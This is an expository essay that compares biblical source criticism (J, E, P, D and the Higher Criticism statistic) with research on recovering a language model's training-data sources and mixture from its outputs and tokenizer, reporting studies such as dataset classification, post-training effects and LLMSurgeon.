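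To compare a chapter with a source, the program tests each word separately. If a word occurs ten times in two texts of equal length, and every time in the same one, the probability of so uneven a split by chance is about 0.002. The program sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest and calculates

HC = max over i of √N × (i/N − pᵢ) / √(i/N × (1 − i/N))

where N is the number of words and pᵢ is the i-th smallest probability. By chance, about 50 words in 1,000 should have probabilities of 0.05 or less. If 100 do, the score is at least 5.3. HC stands for Higher Criticism, a name the statistician John Tukey gave to this kind of test and an old name for the study of the Bible's sources. The program then assigns the chapter to the source for which its score is most typical.

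The researchers removed one chapter at a time and had the program assign it to a source using the other chapters. The program rejected all three sources for 1 Kings 8. Of the other 49 chapters, it assigned 41 correctly, or 84%. It was right about 21 of the 22 chapters from P, but only 7 of 9 from D and 13 of 18 from the Deuteronomistic History. Five of its eight mistakes confused D with the Deuteronomistic History. Even with labelled examples, sources that share much of their vocabulary are hard to separate.

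### No sign of J and E

Dershowitz and colleagues also had their program divide Genesis to Numbers into three groups, and then divide the non-P material into two. Neither attempt produced anything like J and E, even among the clearest passages. The researchers suggest that either J and E are too similar in wording for the method to separate them, or the traditional division is wrong.

The way the program works suggests a third explanation. It starts with whole chapters and needs enough of them from a single source to identify its typical wording. Much of P comes in whole chapters, but E has very few, and critics divide many of the others between J and E, sometimes in the middle of a verse, as in the sale of Joseph. The program could therefore have too few unmixed chapters to separate J from E even if their wording differs noticeably. And if non-P contains more than two sources, the largest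 difference within it might be between, for instance, the stories of Genesis and the laws in Exodus 21–23, rather than between J and E.

How strongly a failure to find J and E counts against them therefore depends on how likely the program was to find them if they existed. Suppose a critic gives the traditional division a 50% chance of being right, and the program would recover that division 30% of the time if it were right and produce something similar 5% of the time if it were wrong. After a failure, the probability that the division is right falls only to 42%. If the program would recover a correct division 90% of the time, the same failure would reduce the probability to about 10%. Nobody has measured how often a program would recover sources like J and E.

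Researchers could test the program on known composites that resemble the problem more closely than Jer-iel does. Each composite would combine two writers telling similar stories, one of them surviving only in extracts, in pieces as short as those in the critics' division, with some additions by other people. Since nobody knows how similar J and E were, the pairs of writers should range from very different to nearly indistinguishable. If the program usually separated even similar writers, its failure on non-P would count heavily against the traditional division.

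Another test could use the disputed passages, which critics had assigned to J or E by plot alone. Researchers would remove the divine names and the standard vocabulary pairs, train a classifier on some of the stories, and see whether it assigned the remaining stories better than classifiers trained on shifted labels. If it did, that would mean that J and E do differ in wording and that the earlier program was not sensitive enough. If it did not, the result would favour the view that the division is wrong, provided the same classifier had worked on known composites of similar size.

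Success in this test could also come from a shared theme, because neighbouring passages tend to be about the same thing. To check for this, Yoffe, Dershowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Influence of Sequentially Correlated Literary Properties in Textual Classification*, measure how strongly a program's labels for nearby passages tend to match, then generate random sequences of labels with the same tendency. If the random labels agree with a proposed division as well as the program's labels do, theme could explain the result. In trials on English prose, classifiers trained on labelled examples were more likely to mistake theme for style than programs that worked without such examples. The researchers regard the existing results on the Bible as open to interpretation.

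Even a clear failure in both tests would not disprove E's existence. Two people from the same period and profession might write almost identically, and the strongest evidence for two stories in Genesis 37 is that they contradict each other, which a word count cannot detect. The result counts more strongly against the traditional lists of J's and E's favourite words. If those lists reflected a broad difference in vocabulary, one might expect a program that compares hundreds of synonym sets to find some trace of it.

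No study published up to 2026 seems to have recovered J and E. Yehuda Radday and Haim Shore made the earliest large attempt in *Genesis: An Authorship Study* (1985) and concluded that Genesis is a unity. They tested whether the parts into which critics divide the book differed enough to come from different writers. Dershowitz and colleagues find this design unconvincing without a test on a known composite. In 2025, Yoffe and colleagues called both Radday and Shore's study and that of Dershowitz and colleagues supervised, and said that hand-picked markers made their claims somewhat circular. The criticism is less fair to Dershowitz and colleagues, who gave their program no labelled verses.

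None of the newer studies looked for J and E. Faigenbaum-Golovin and colleagues tested Genesis 20 and 22, the two chapters most often credited to E, but grouped them with chapters 14, 15 and 24 as "late Abraham material". The group was classified as unlikely to come from D, P or the Deuteronomistic History. The comparison included no examples of J or E, and good examples of E would be hard to collect. The program's accuracy was poor on texts of fewer than ten verses, and many of the pieces critics assign to E are shorter than that.

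## Whether a dataset's signature survives training

Unlike J and E, some training datasets are still available, and a few developers have trained a model on only one of them. An investigator can therefore check whether such a model's output carries the signature of its training data. If it didn't, there would be little point in looking for a model's sources in its wording.

### Telling web datasets apart

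Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, began with seven large public datasets of web text, all taken from Common Crawl. The teams that built these datasets followed similar steps. They extracted the text from each page, used simple rules to discard unsuitable pages (a curly bracket, for example, suggests program code) and removed duplicates. For four of the seven, they also used a trained program to select better pages.

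The test, called dataset classification, comes from computer vision, where Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced it in 2011. A classifier predicts which dataset a single text came from. Mansour and Heckel made one by replacing the last layer of a small language model with 160 million parameters, so that it predicted the dataset instead of the next token. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each dataset and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each.

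Three of the collections, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, had gone through only the basic steps. The classifier still assigned 74.8% of their texts correctly, compared with 33.3% by chance. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it reached about 88%. Two machine-learning researchers who studied some examples of each and then sorted 100 unlabelled texts averaged 63%. The comparison is uneven because the classifier had trained on several hundred thousand texts, but it shows that two datasets can look alike to an expert and still differ in ways a program can measure.

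The hardest pair was C4 and the web portion of a collection called Dolma, which the classifier told apart 69.4% of the time. It could tell DCLM-Baseline from any of the others at least 97% of the time. When Mansour and Heckel used six sources that included program code, Wikipedia and scientific papers, it scored 98.3%. As with P, an unusual kind of source is easy to separate.

Longer texts were easier to classify. When the researchers joined several texts from the same dataset until they had 2,048 tokens, accuracy on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb rose to 95.2%, about ten points higher than on single texts of nearly the same length. This is probably because texts by different people provide fairly independent pieces of evidence, whereas one long text repeats one writer's habits. Someone studying a model can generate as many separate texts as they want, while someone studying Genesis has only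 fifty chapters.

### What the signature consists of

To find out how the classifier told C4 from FineWeb, Mansour and Heckel altered the texts from both datasets and trained a new classifier on each altered version. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in every case.

| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, with the same format | 83.2% |
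| Rewritten more freely, at the same length | 79.5% |
| Original wording, with line breaks, lists and extra spaces removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten, with an instruction to avoid most formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Another language model, GPT-4o mini, did the rewriting. Replacing much of the wording led to a drop of only four to eight points, while removing the formatting led to a drop of fifteen. Format therefore seems to matter more than wording for this pair, although neither explains everything. The last row ignores word order, so "I like apples but not bananas" counts the same as "I like bananas but not apples". It also comes from a simpler method than the other rows, which may account for some of the drop.

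Some of these signs come from how the text was processed rather than from its writers. The software that extracted DCLM-Baseline's text from web pages often put a blank line between sentences, which makes the dataset very easy to recognise. This is good evidence for identifying a dataset, because the source is the collection, including whatever its makers did to it. A biblical critic looking for an author would attribute such a pattern to a scribe and ignore it.

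Some clues also survive rewriting and reformatting. FineWeb's texts average 700 tokens, against 477 in C4, and they were still longer after all three kinds of rewriting. C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019, so a text that mentions the COVID-19 pandemic can't be from C4 but could be from FineWeb, which includes later crawls. Broad subject matter is probably a weaker clue, since C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had similar mixes when GPT-4o mini sorted samples into thirteen themes.

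Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested the role of subject matter more directly. They took seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots and deleted giveaways such as one collection's placeholders for names. A classifier given only the users' messages identified the collection 53.3% of the time, against 14.3% by chance. For three pairs of collections, they then selected subsets with the same mix of topics, tasks, types of follow-up and lengths. Accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points, to between 75% and 83%. The categories were broad, so finer differences in subject could remain, but the studies of P mostly lacked this kind of control.

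A dataset can have a signature without a style of its own. Suppose there are two kinds of text, A and B, that a classifier can always tell apart. Dataset X is 70% A and 30% B, and dataset Y is the reverse. The best rule is to assign every A text to X and every B text to Y, which is right 70% of the time. But this rule misclassifies every A text in Y, even though the classifier always recognizes it as A. Mansour and Heckel regard this as a fundamental limitation of the method. It also affects models, because a model trained on Y would generate many A texts, which the classifier would assign to X.

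### From the dataset to the model's own text

Mansour and Heckel next looked at three models, each pretrained by its developers on a single dataset: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a smaller model on FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. None had gone through post-training.

The researchers started each model with a single token, drawn from the first tokens of the texts in its training data, so that words that often begin training texts would also often begin generated ones. The model then wrote the rest. A longer prompt would have influenced the result, because a model continues a paragraph about football in the style of the football pages it has seen. Almost any kind of text can follow a single token, so a large sample should resemble the training data as a whole.

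A classifier trained only on the three datasets assigned 89.15% of the generated texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% of texts from the datasets themselves. Almost all of the signature that the classifier relied on had therefore passed into the models.

These three datasets are easy to tell apart, however, because one has the blank lines and another is full of science and education. The result doesn't show that a subtler difference, like the one between C4 and FineWeb, would survive training equally well. The opening token also gives the classifier a hint, though it is only one token in the whole text.

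The models did not reproduce their data perfectly, since a classifier could tell generated text from the original dataset about 90% of the time for each of the three. A classifier trained on the models' outputs could tell the three models apart with 95.6% accuracy, which is higher than the score on the datasets, probably because each model adds its own signature. An investigator trying to identify the data should therefore train the classifier on the datasets, since one trained on outputs may learn to recognise the models instead.

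The three models also came from different developers and differed in size. Suh and Chang removed this problem by fine-tuning copies of the same base model to play the user, each on a different collection of conversations. For each comparison, they gave two copies the same list of goals, drawn from a third collection, and had both talk to the same assistant. A classifier trained on real conversations then identified the collection a copy was fine-tuned on between 59.3% and 75.1% of the time, depending on the pair, with chance at 50%. On real conversations, its accuracy for the same ten pairs ranged from 62.8% to 97.1%.

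The signature survived in this better-controlled experiment but was much weaker. Giving both copies the same goals removed most differences in subject, and fine-tuning an existing model probably leaves a weaker signature than training one from scratch. Other models may therefore fall short of the 89% from the first experiment.

### Which features models reproduce

A model's output seems to reflect the kinds of text in its training data better than the details of their sentences. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) catalogued 92 base models and sampled thousands of texts from each, prompting them with only the beginning-of-text marker. They sorted the texts into categories such as web, code and books. Among models with documented training data, the amount of web text in the output correlated closely with the amount in the data (0.916). Features such as sentence length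 and grammatical complexity tracked the data less closely.

Grammatical habits do carry over from training data in a general way. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) examined the grammatical patterns that OLMo, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, tends to repeat. The study found 75% of those patterns in OLMo's pretraining data, compared with 34% of other, randomly chosen sequences. This suggests that most of the patterns did not originate in fine-tuning. But this overlap can't identify a particular dataset, because common patterns of English grammar occur in nearly all of them.

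*Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) tested finished Llama and Mistral assistants. The models completed Wikipedia and news articles from their openings and answered questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Their sentences were nearly always less varied in structure than the human ones, and very complex sentences were often rarer. But the models tended to exaggerate the differences between the three kinds of text, making encyclopedia and news prose more complex on average than the originals and the simple explanations about as simple or simpler.

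A model may clearly learn a source's style but use its constructions at different rates. If a source uses a construction 5% of the time, the model may use it 8% or 2% of the time. The models also changed small details that might have identified a source. Llama 2 replaced British spellings in *-ise* with American *-ize* and added concluding remarks to Wikipedia articles, which normally have none.

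### Post-training as an editor

A redactor can add words, smooth over differences between sources, or keep one of two parallel accounts and drop the other. Post-training has similar effects on a model's output. In Mansour and Heckel's experiments, it weakened the dataset signatures without erasing them. A classifier that distinguished RefinedWeb from DCLM-Baseline with 99.0% accuracy scored 97.4% on text from the two corresponding base models and 89.1% on text from their fine-tuned versions. Blank lines make this pair unusually easy to tell apart, so a subtler signature might have disappeared.

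Post-training clearly makes some words more frequent. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of a Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The verb "underscore" went from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the tuned one. "Nuanced" increased by more than 8,000%, but that figure means little because the base version used the word only once or twice.

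Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts, one of which had more of these words. Participants chose the abstract with more of them 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference. Training on human rankings could turn this slight preference into much heavier use of the words. But the tuned model had also learned from example responses, which may have supplied some of them. Either way, an investigator who took "underscore" as a sign of academic papers in the pretraining data could be wrong, because the word may have come from tuning.

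Formatting is even more vulnerable. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, deleted everything from models' outputs except Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists. A classifier could still tell which of four tuned models had written a text 77.7% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but its accuracy was only 38.5% for the base versions. The comparison isn't exact, because the tuned models answered chat prompts while the base models continued web pages. Still, format was the strongest part of the signature that separated C4 from FineWeb, and post-training appears to replace it.

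Tuning can also make a feature rarer. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) examined ten essays from each version of Llama 3.1 8B and counted 28 Markdown features in the base version's essays and five in the tuned version's. The base version also used four em dashes and the tuned version none. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base version's essays about 5% of the time, so the dashes are weak evidence of a difference.

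The smoothing shows up in broader measures of style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of British texts and compared the models' continuations with the human authors' own. The base version of the largest Llama 3.1 came closest, and its style shifted from the opening about as much as the human authors' style did. The tuned version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of these all scored nearly the same on two of the measures. Most models imitated narrative style easily but used too few expressions that depend on the situation, such as "here" and "yesterday".

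Base models don't copy human style perfectly either. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) examined 24 stylistic features in 13 base and tuned models and found that, on average, about 20 of the features fell outside a 10% tolerance. The tuned models did no better. This doesn't contradict Milička and colleagues, because counting the features that exceed a low threshold doesn't measure how far they exceed it.

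### One format survives

Reinforcement learning is the closest equivalent to a redactor who drops one of two accounts. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mathematics datasets. Three of these had worked answers in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 used program code, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models further on school mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers but not style.

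The models quickly converged on the format of one dataset and nearly stopped using the others. That format was not always the most common or the most accurate at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, but switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar split but converged on OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate. A larger model converged on ordinary language, its rarest format at the start.

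After this kind of training, the share of answers in each format is very weak evidence of each dataset's share of the training data. A format that has vanished from the output may have been common in that data. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model preserved some of the minority answers, so how much information survives depends partly on the strength of that penalty, which outsiders rarely know.

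A model's output sometimes narrows for reasons other than reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3 through training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

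| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning on examples | Training on preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the answers of only two teacher models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of examples. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the data as well as the method. They measured variety of meaning, and variety of wording often stayed the same or increased, so a loss on their measure does not prove that a verbal signature has gone.

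### Where the comparison with a redactor fails

Post-training changes the parameters behind every sentence a model writes, so its effects can't be set aside the way a critic hopes to set aside a redactor's additions. Deleting the word "underscore" from a text would not recover what the base model would have written.

Fine-tuning also brings in new sources, so it is more like adding another document than like editing. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models from different companies on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The new material hid most of the difference between the models, and a classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

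The way an investigator prompts a model can determine which layer of its training shows in its output. Mansour and Heckel point out that many assistants, given a single token, simply offer to help. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that a model may write text resembling its post-training examples if the prompt contains only the formatting that normally surrounds a chat message. Standing instructions also affect style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long instructions that ChatGPT used, its style was closer to that of newer models than to its own style under short instructions. Biblical scholars don't have to control for such effects, because the wording of Genesis doesn't change with how they study it.

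Investigators of a language model have one advantage over biblical critics, because they can sometimes study the model as it was before fine-tuning. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI have released base models alongside the tuned ones, so anyone can sample text from the base models and look for dataset signatures there. If an assistant's base model is secret, investigators have only the tuned model to study.

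## Estimating the mix of training sources from a model's outputs

An investigator can estimate a base model's training mix by having it write thousands of texts, sorting them by source with a classifier, and counting the texts in each category. The classifier's mistakes rarely cancel out, so they distort the estimate. If web pages make up 80% of the output and the classifier mislabels one in fifty of them as a Wikipedia article, those errors add 1.6 percentage points to Wikipedia's estimated share, even if the model never saw Wikipedia. The investigator can measure the classifier's error rates beforehand on texts from known sources and correct for them.

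### Correcting the count

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, built a method around this correction. It has five steps:

1. Fix a list of possible sources. For general-purpose models they used six: web pages, code from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers from arXiv, and StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.
2. Train a classifier on examples of each source. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 documents per source.
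3. Measure the classifier's mistakes on other documents from the same sources. The results form a confusion matrix C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the average probability that the classifier gives to source j when the text really comes from source i.
4. Have the model under investigation write many texts from neutral prompts, which don't push it toward any subject or style. Average the classifier's predictions over all of them to get p̄.
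5. Find the proportions π for which Cᵀπ comes closest to p̄, with no proportion below zero and all of them adding up to one.

Two sources are enough to show how the last step works. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of A texts as "A", along with 30% of B texts, and it labels 60% of the model's output as "A". A plain count would put A's share at 60%. The correction solves

0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.6

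which gives π = 0.5.

Solving the equation means dividing by the difference between the two rates, here 0.6, so an error of 0.02 in the observed share shifts the estimate of π by about 0.03. If the classifier labelled 55% of A texts and 45% of B texts as "A", the difference would be only 0.1, and the same error would shift the estimate by 0.2. Sampling 600 texts gives a typical error of about 0.02 in the observed share. An investigator would need more than 22,000 texts to estimate π as precisely with the weaker classifier.

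The correction assumes label shift, which means that the shares of the sources may change but text of each kind looks the same in the model's output as in the training data. If this assumption fails, larger samples don't remove the error. For example, if the model imitates A imperfectly and the classifier recognises only 86% of the imitations, a true share of 0.5 leads to an estimate of 0.47. The assumption is never exactly true, since a classifier can usually tell generated text from the original dataset.

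Even a perfect correction recovers only the mix of sources in the model's output. Luo and colleagues accept that this may differ slightly from the training mix, and warn that heavy post-training could make the difference much larger.

### Scores and simple guesses

To score an estimate, Luo and colleagues compare it with the developers' published mix:

overlap = 1 − ½ Σ |true share − estimated share|

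With six sources, the method scored 95.14% on Meta's LLaMA-1 7B (2023). A guess can also score well in this test, because all the models trained mostly on web pages. Someone who answered "all web" every time, without looking at any output, would score exactly the web's true share. A slightly better-informed person could use LLaMA-1's published mix as the answer for every other model. The last two columns below give the scores of these guesses, calculated from the true shares in the paper.

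| Model | The method | "All web" | LLaMA-1's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 95.14% | 81.6% | Not applicable |
| LLaMA-1 65B | 94.26% | 81.6% | Not applicable |
| OLMo 1B | 94.46% | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| Amber | 78.87% | 68.5% | 81.2% |
| OLMo 2 | 89.18% | 95.5% | 86.1% |
| Olmo 3 | 86.41% | 76.9% | 89.2% |

Across the four models other than LLaMA-1, the method averages 87.2% overlap and the copied mix 86.8%. The method does better than guessing "all web", which fails badly when a model trained on a lot of code. But anyone reporting an overlap score should also report the score of a simple guess.

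Luo and colleagues compared their method with weaker baselines. They adapted membership inference tools, which predict whether a particular text was in the training data, by counting how many texts from each source a tool flagged. None of these scored above 50% on the six-source models. Most scored close to what a guess of equal shares for every source would have scored, which is 35.1% for LLaMA-1. One, listed as Ref, scored 35.15% and 35.09% on the two LLaMA-1 models. The tools were apparently flagging about the same number of texts from every source, so outperforming them is only weak evidence that a method works.

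The researchers also trained three small GPT-2 models on their own data mixes, which better shows how the method handles unusual data. The method scored 87.53% on a mix heavy in web text. On a more balanced mix it scored 75.62%, while guessing equal shares would have scored 82.9%. It scored only 50.15% on a mix that was 70% books, and an investigator would presumably most want to know about unusual mixes like that one.

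### Sources that look alike

Accuracy falls as the list of sources gets longer. Luo and colleagues used 17 sources for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and scored between 61.86% and 65.98%. Some of the errors for the largest model, Pythia 12B, came from mixing up similar sources. The estimate for PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, was 4.7% instead of 16.7%, and the estimate for NIH ExPorter, which contains summaries of medical research grants, was 7.5% instead of 0.35%. Merging these two with a third medical source, PubMed abstracts, would raise the score from 66% to about 73%.

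For StarCoder, a model trained on code, the researchers listed 87 programming languages, and the score was 30.37%. The method estimated that the training data contained no Java or JavaScript, which actually made up 13% and 10% of it, and that 27% was Python, when the true share was 9%. The average error was 1.8 percentage points per language, which Luo and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but this is larger than the average share across the 87 languages, which is about 1.1%.

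The clearest failure involves C4, a filtered subset of Common Crawl. The researchers normally count both as web pages, but when they listed them separately, the score for LLaMA-1 7B fell from 95.14% to 42.42%. LLaMA-1's published mix is 67% Common Crawl and 15% C4. If the estimates for the other sources hardly changed, the method must have assigned about 53 points of Common Crawl's share to C4, nearly reversing the two. The larger LLaMA-1, trained on the same mix, scored 42.52%, so this looks like a consistent bias rather than sampling error.

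A classifier can probably separate C4 from Common Crawl, although Luo and colleagues say it can't because the two have essentially the same distribution of text. Mansour and Heckel separated six sources, including these two, with 98.25% accuracy. Even if all the mistakes had involved C4 and Common Crawl, their classifier would have labeled about 95% of the texts from those two correctly. It had probably trained on far more text than 5,000 web pages per source. But two datasets that differ measurably can still be hard to separate once a model has learned from both. When Mansour and Heckel applied a similar classifier to a model's output, it counted some of the Common Crawl text as C4.

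J and E are a harder case of the same problem, because critics have no text that certainly comes from either source. An investigator studying C4 and Common Crawl can collect labelled examples and use a confusion matrix to see that the classifier mixes them up, but critics can't test their own attributions this way. Scholars who speak only of non-P have in effect merged J and E, as Luo and colleagues merged C4 and Common Crawl, to get a category they can identify more reliably.

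### Small sources

Luo and colleagues settled all their choices on earlier models before trying Olmo 3, so its result is the fairest test of the method. The estimate for web pages was close, but those for the smaller sources were poor, partly because the list of sources didn't fit the data. The "true" shares in the paper match an experimental mix of 157 billion tokens that Ettinger and colleagues describe, rather than the final mix. The experimental mix had no source of books or StackExchange pages. Luo and colleagues labeled academic PDFs as books and web pages about mathematics as StackExchange.

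| Label in the test | What the data was | Share of tokens | Share of documents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Common Crawl pages | 76.9% | 81.3% | 75.4% |
| GitHub | Program code | 7.1% | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| Books | Academic PDFs | 12.6% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| StackExchange | Web pages about mathematics | 2.6% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ArXiv | Papers in LaTeX format | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.1% | 8.3% |

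An investigator with only the last column would think that Wikipedia was the third-largest source, when it was the smallest. The score also depends on how the sources are labeled. Counting the PDFs with the scientific papers and the mathematics pages with the web, and using the final mix, would lower it from 86.4% to about 82%. OLMo 2 has the same problem. Luo and colleagues give books 1.5% and StackExchange 0.3%, but neither is among the OLMo 2 pretraining sources listed in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership inference.

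In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually define data categories by source, and that these categories are often too coarse and vary between studies. A published mix is therefore not always reliable for checking an estimate that uses someone else's categories.

Some of the errors may arise because developers usually report shares of tokens, while the method counts texts. A long PDF supplies many more tokens than a web page, but how often a model starts a new text of either kind may depend on how often documents of that kind appeared in training. The estimates for code and PDFs are much closer to the shares in the documents column, calculated from Ettinger and colleagues' counts, than to the shares of tokens. Measured against documents, the overall score would be about 90.5%. This can't be the whole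 explanation, because books are also long, yet the estimate for books in LLaMA-1 7B was 4.47%, almost exactly the published 4.48%. An investigator should decide before sampling whether to estimate shares of tokens or of documents.

An estimate near zero doesn't mean a source was absent. ArXiv papers and StackExchange pages each made up about 2.5% of LLaMA-1's data, but the method estimated each at below 0.1%.

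### Prompts and the age of the models

Luo and colleagues tried six styles of prompt. These are the scores for three models:

| Prompt style | OLMo 1B | LLaMA-1 7B | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 94.46% | 95.14% | 78.87% |
| Instructional | 80.50% | 89.38% | 70.34% |
| Expository | 22.71% | 90.60% | 91.53% |
| Conversational | 85.18% | 85.70% | 92.35% |
| Mathematical | 79.48% | 79.56% | 67.15% |
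| Coding | 22.72% | 66.65% | 36.78% |

Coding prompts produce too much code. It is less clear why expository prompts, which ask for explanations, make the estimate much worse for OLMo but improve the one for Amber by almost 13 points. Neutral prompts are the safest choice overall, but the researchers know this only because they already knew the models' actual training mixes. Someone studying a model that behaved like Amber but whose training mix was secret would have no reason to switch to conversational prompts. They could at least try several prompt styles and report how much the estimates vary.

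The eight models in the main test date from 2021 to 2024, and the newest model the researchers tried, Olmo 3, is from late 2025. Current assistants have usually had much more post-training than these models. Luo and colleagues suggest that future work might find a way to reverse the effects of post-training on the output, but they don't have one.

### Sources missing from the list

The method divides all of the model's output among the listed sources, so it can't detect a source missing from the list. Suppose the model in the two-source example was trained on 40% A, 40% B and 20% of a third source, C, and the classifier labels 70% of C texts as "A". It will then label 62% of the output as "A", and the corrected estimate will be 53% A and 47% B.

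The investigator couldn't tell from that result that the list of sources was incomplete. With as many possible labels as sources, some set of proportions normally fits the average prediction exactly, whether or not the list is complete. The only warning is when an exact fit would need a negative share. If the classifier in the example labelled just 20% of the output as "A", the equation would give π = −0.17. A negative share is impossible, so the output must contain something that wasn't in the classifier's tests. But the method doesn't allow negative shares, so it would report zero and hide the problem. Solving the equation without that restriction first would reveal it.

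This problem may already affect the tests on the Pile. Luo and colleagues left out five of the Pile's sources because of copyright, although the models had presumably trained on them.

The method works better when a suspected source is added to the list of categories. Luo and colleagues trained three more GPT-2 models, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts for studying toxic language. With "toxic" as an eighth category, the method estimated its share at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. These estimates ranked the models correctly and roughly matched the differences between them, so the method could help decide which of several models to examine first.

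All three estimates were two to three points too high, however, and the researchers don't report one for a model trained on no toxic data. If the same bias applies there, the estimate for such a model would be 2% or 3% toxic data. Their accuracy figures of 97% to 98% are also generous, because they subtract the error from 100%. On that scale, an estimate of no toxic data for the first model would have scored 95%. Since all the toxic text came from one collection, the classifier may have learned to recognise that collection rather than toxic writing in general.

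### Counting without a correction

The correction improved scores only modestly. It raised Luo and colleagues' score on LLaMA-1 7B from 93.42% to 95.14%, and the gain on the other six-source models in that comparison was also under two points. The largest gain was about four points, for StarCoder. The choice of classifier mattered more. Replacing DistilBERT with a classifier based on word counts lowered the score for OLMo 1B from 94.46% to 85.07%.

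A very accurate classifier may not need correcting. Mansour and Heckel simply counted the labels on 2,048 texts from each of two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one trained on four sources and the other on seven. Each text started from one random token. The counts were close to the true proportions for most sources, although Common Crawl and C4 were confused with each other. They then applied the seven-source classifier to the model trained on four sources, and it assigned almost nothing to arXiv or StackExchange, which were absent from that model's training data. This is a useful check, but the estimates for LLaMA-1 show that a near-zero result is convincing only if the same procedure finds those sources in models that did train on them.

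An earlier attempt was less successful. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, generated 100,000 texts from MAP-NEO 7B, a model whose training data is documented, by prompting it with only the marker that begins a text. Their classifier was more than 90% accurate, but they recovered only the shares of Common Crawl and code, the two largest categories. Some of the output was jumbled web markup that would be hard to assign to any source.

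Liang and colleagues had hoped to convert output shares into training shares with a data mixing law, a formula that uses the proportions of sources in a model's training data to predict how well the model will do on each source. Nobody had measured the formula's coefficients for this model, so they used the output shares directly. Their derivation also has a gap, because it treats the average probability of a single text from a source as the probability that the model writes some text from that source. The probability of writing some text from the source also depends on how many such texts there are.

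Liu and colleagues, whose models closely reproduced the share of web text in their training data, found the same weakness with books. The correlation between a category's share of the data and its share of the output was 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic text and 0.68 for code, but only 0.37 for books. The models were trained on only three datasets, so even the high correlations are based on very few distinct mixes. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. If code's share of the output were always half its share of the training data, the correlation would be perfect but every estimate would be too low.

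### Evidence from the tokenizer

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model secret, so that customers can work out what a query will cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tokenizer can be used to infer the mix of text it was trained on.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, roughly single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in its training text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were most common. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a combination typical of program code.

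Each merge limits what the mix could have been. If the algorithm chose pair m at step t, then for every other pair q

Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(q)

where αᵢ is the share of source i and cᵢ is how often the pair occurs in a sample of that source after the earlier merges. Suppose "t" followed by "h" makes up 30 of every 1,000 pairs in English and 5 in code, while a semicolon and line break make up none in English and 20 in code. If the algorithm merged the semicolon and line break first, then 20α ≥ 30(1 − α) + 5α, where α is the share of code, and code must be at least two-thirds of the text. A later merge might show that it is at most 70%. Samples never match the real training text exactly, so some of the limits will conflict, and Hayase and colleagues look for the shares that violate them by the smallest total amount.

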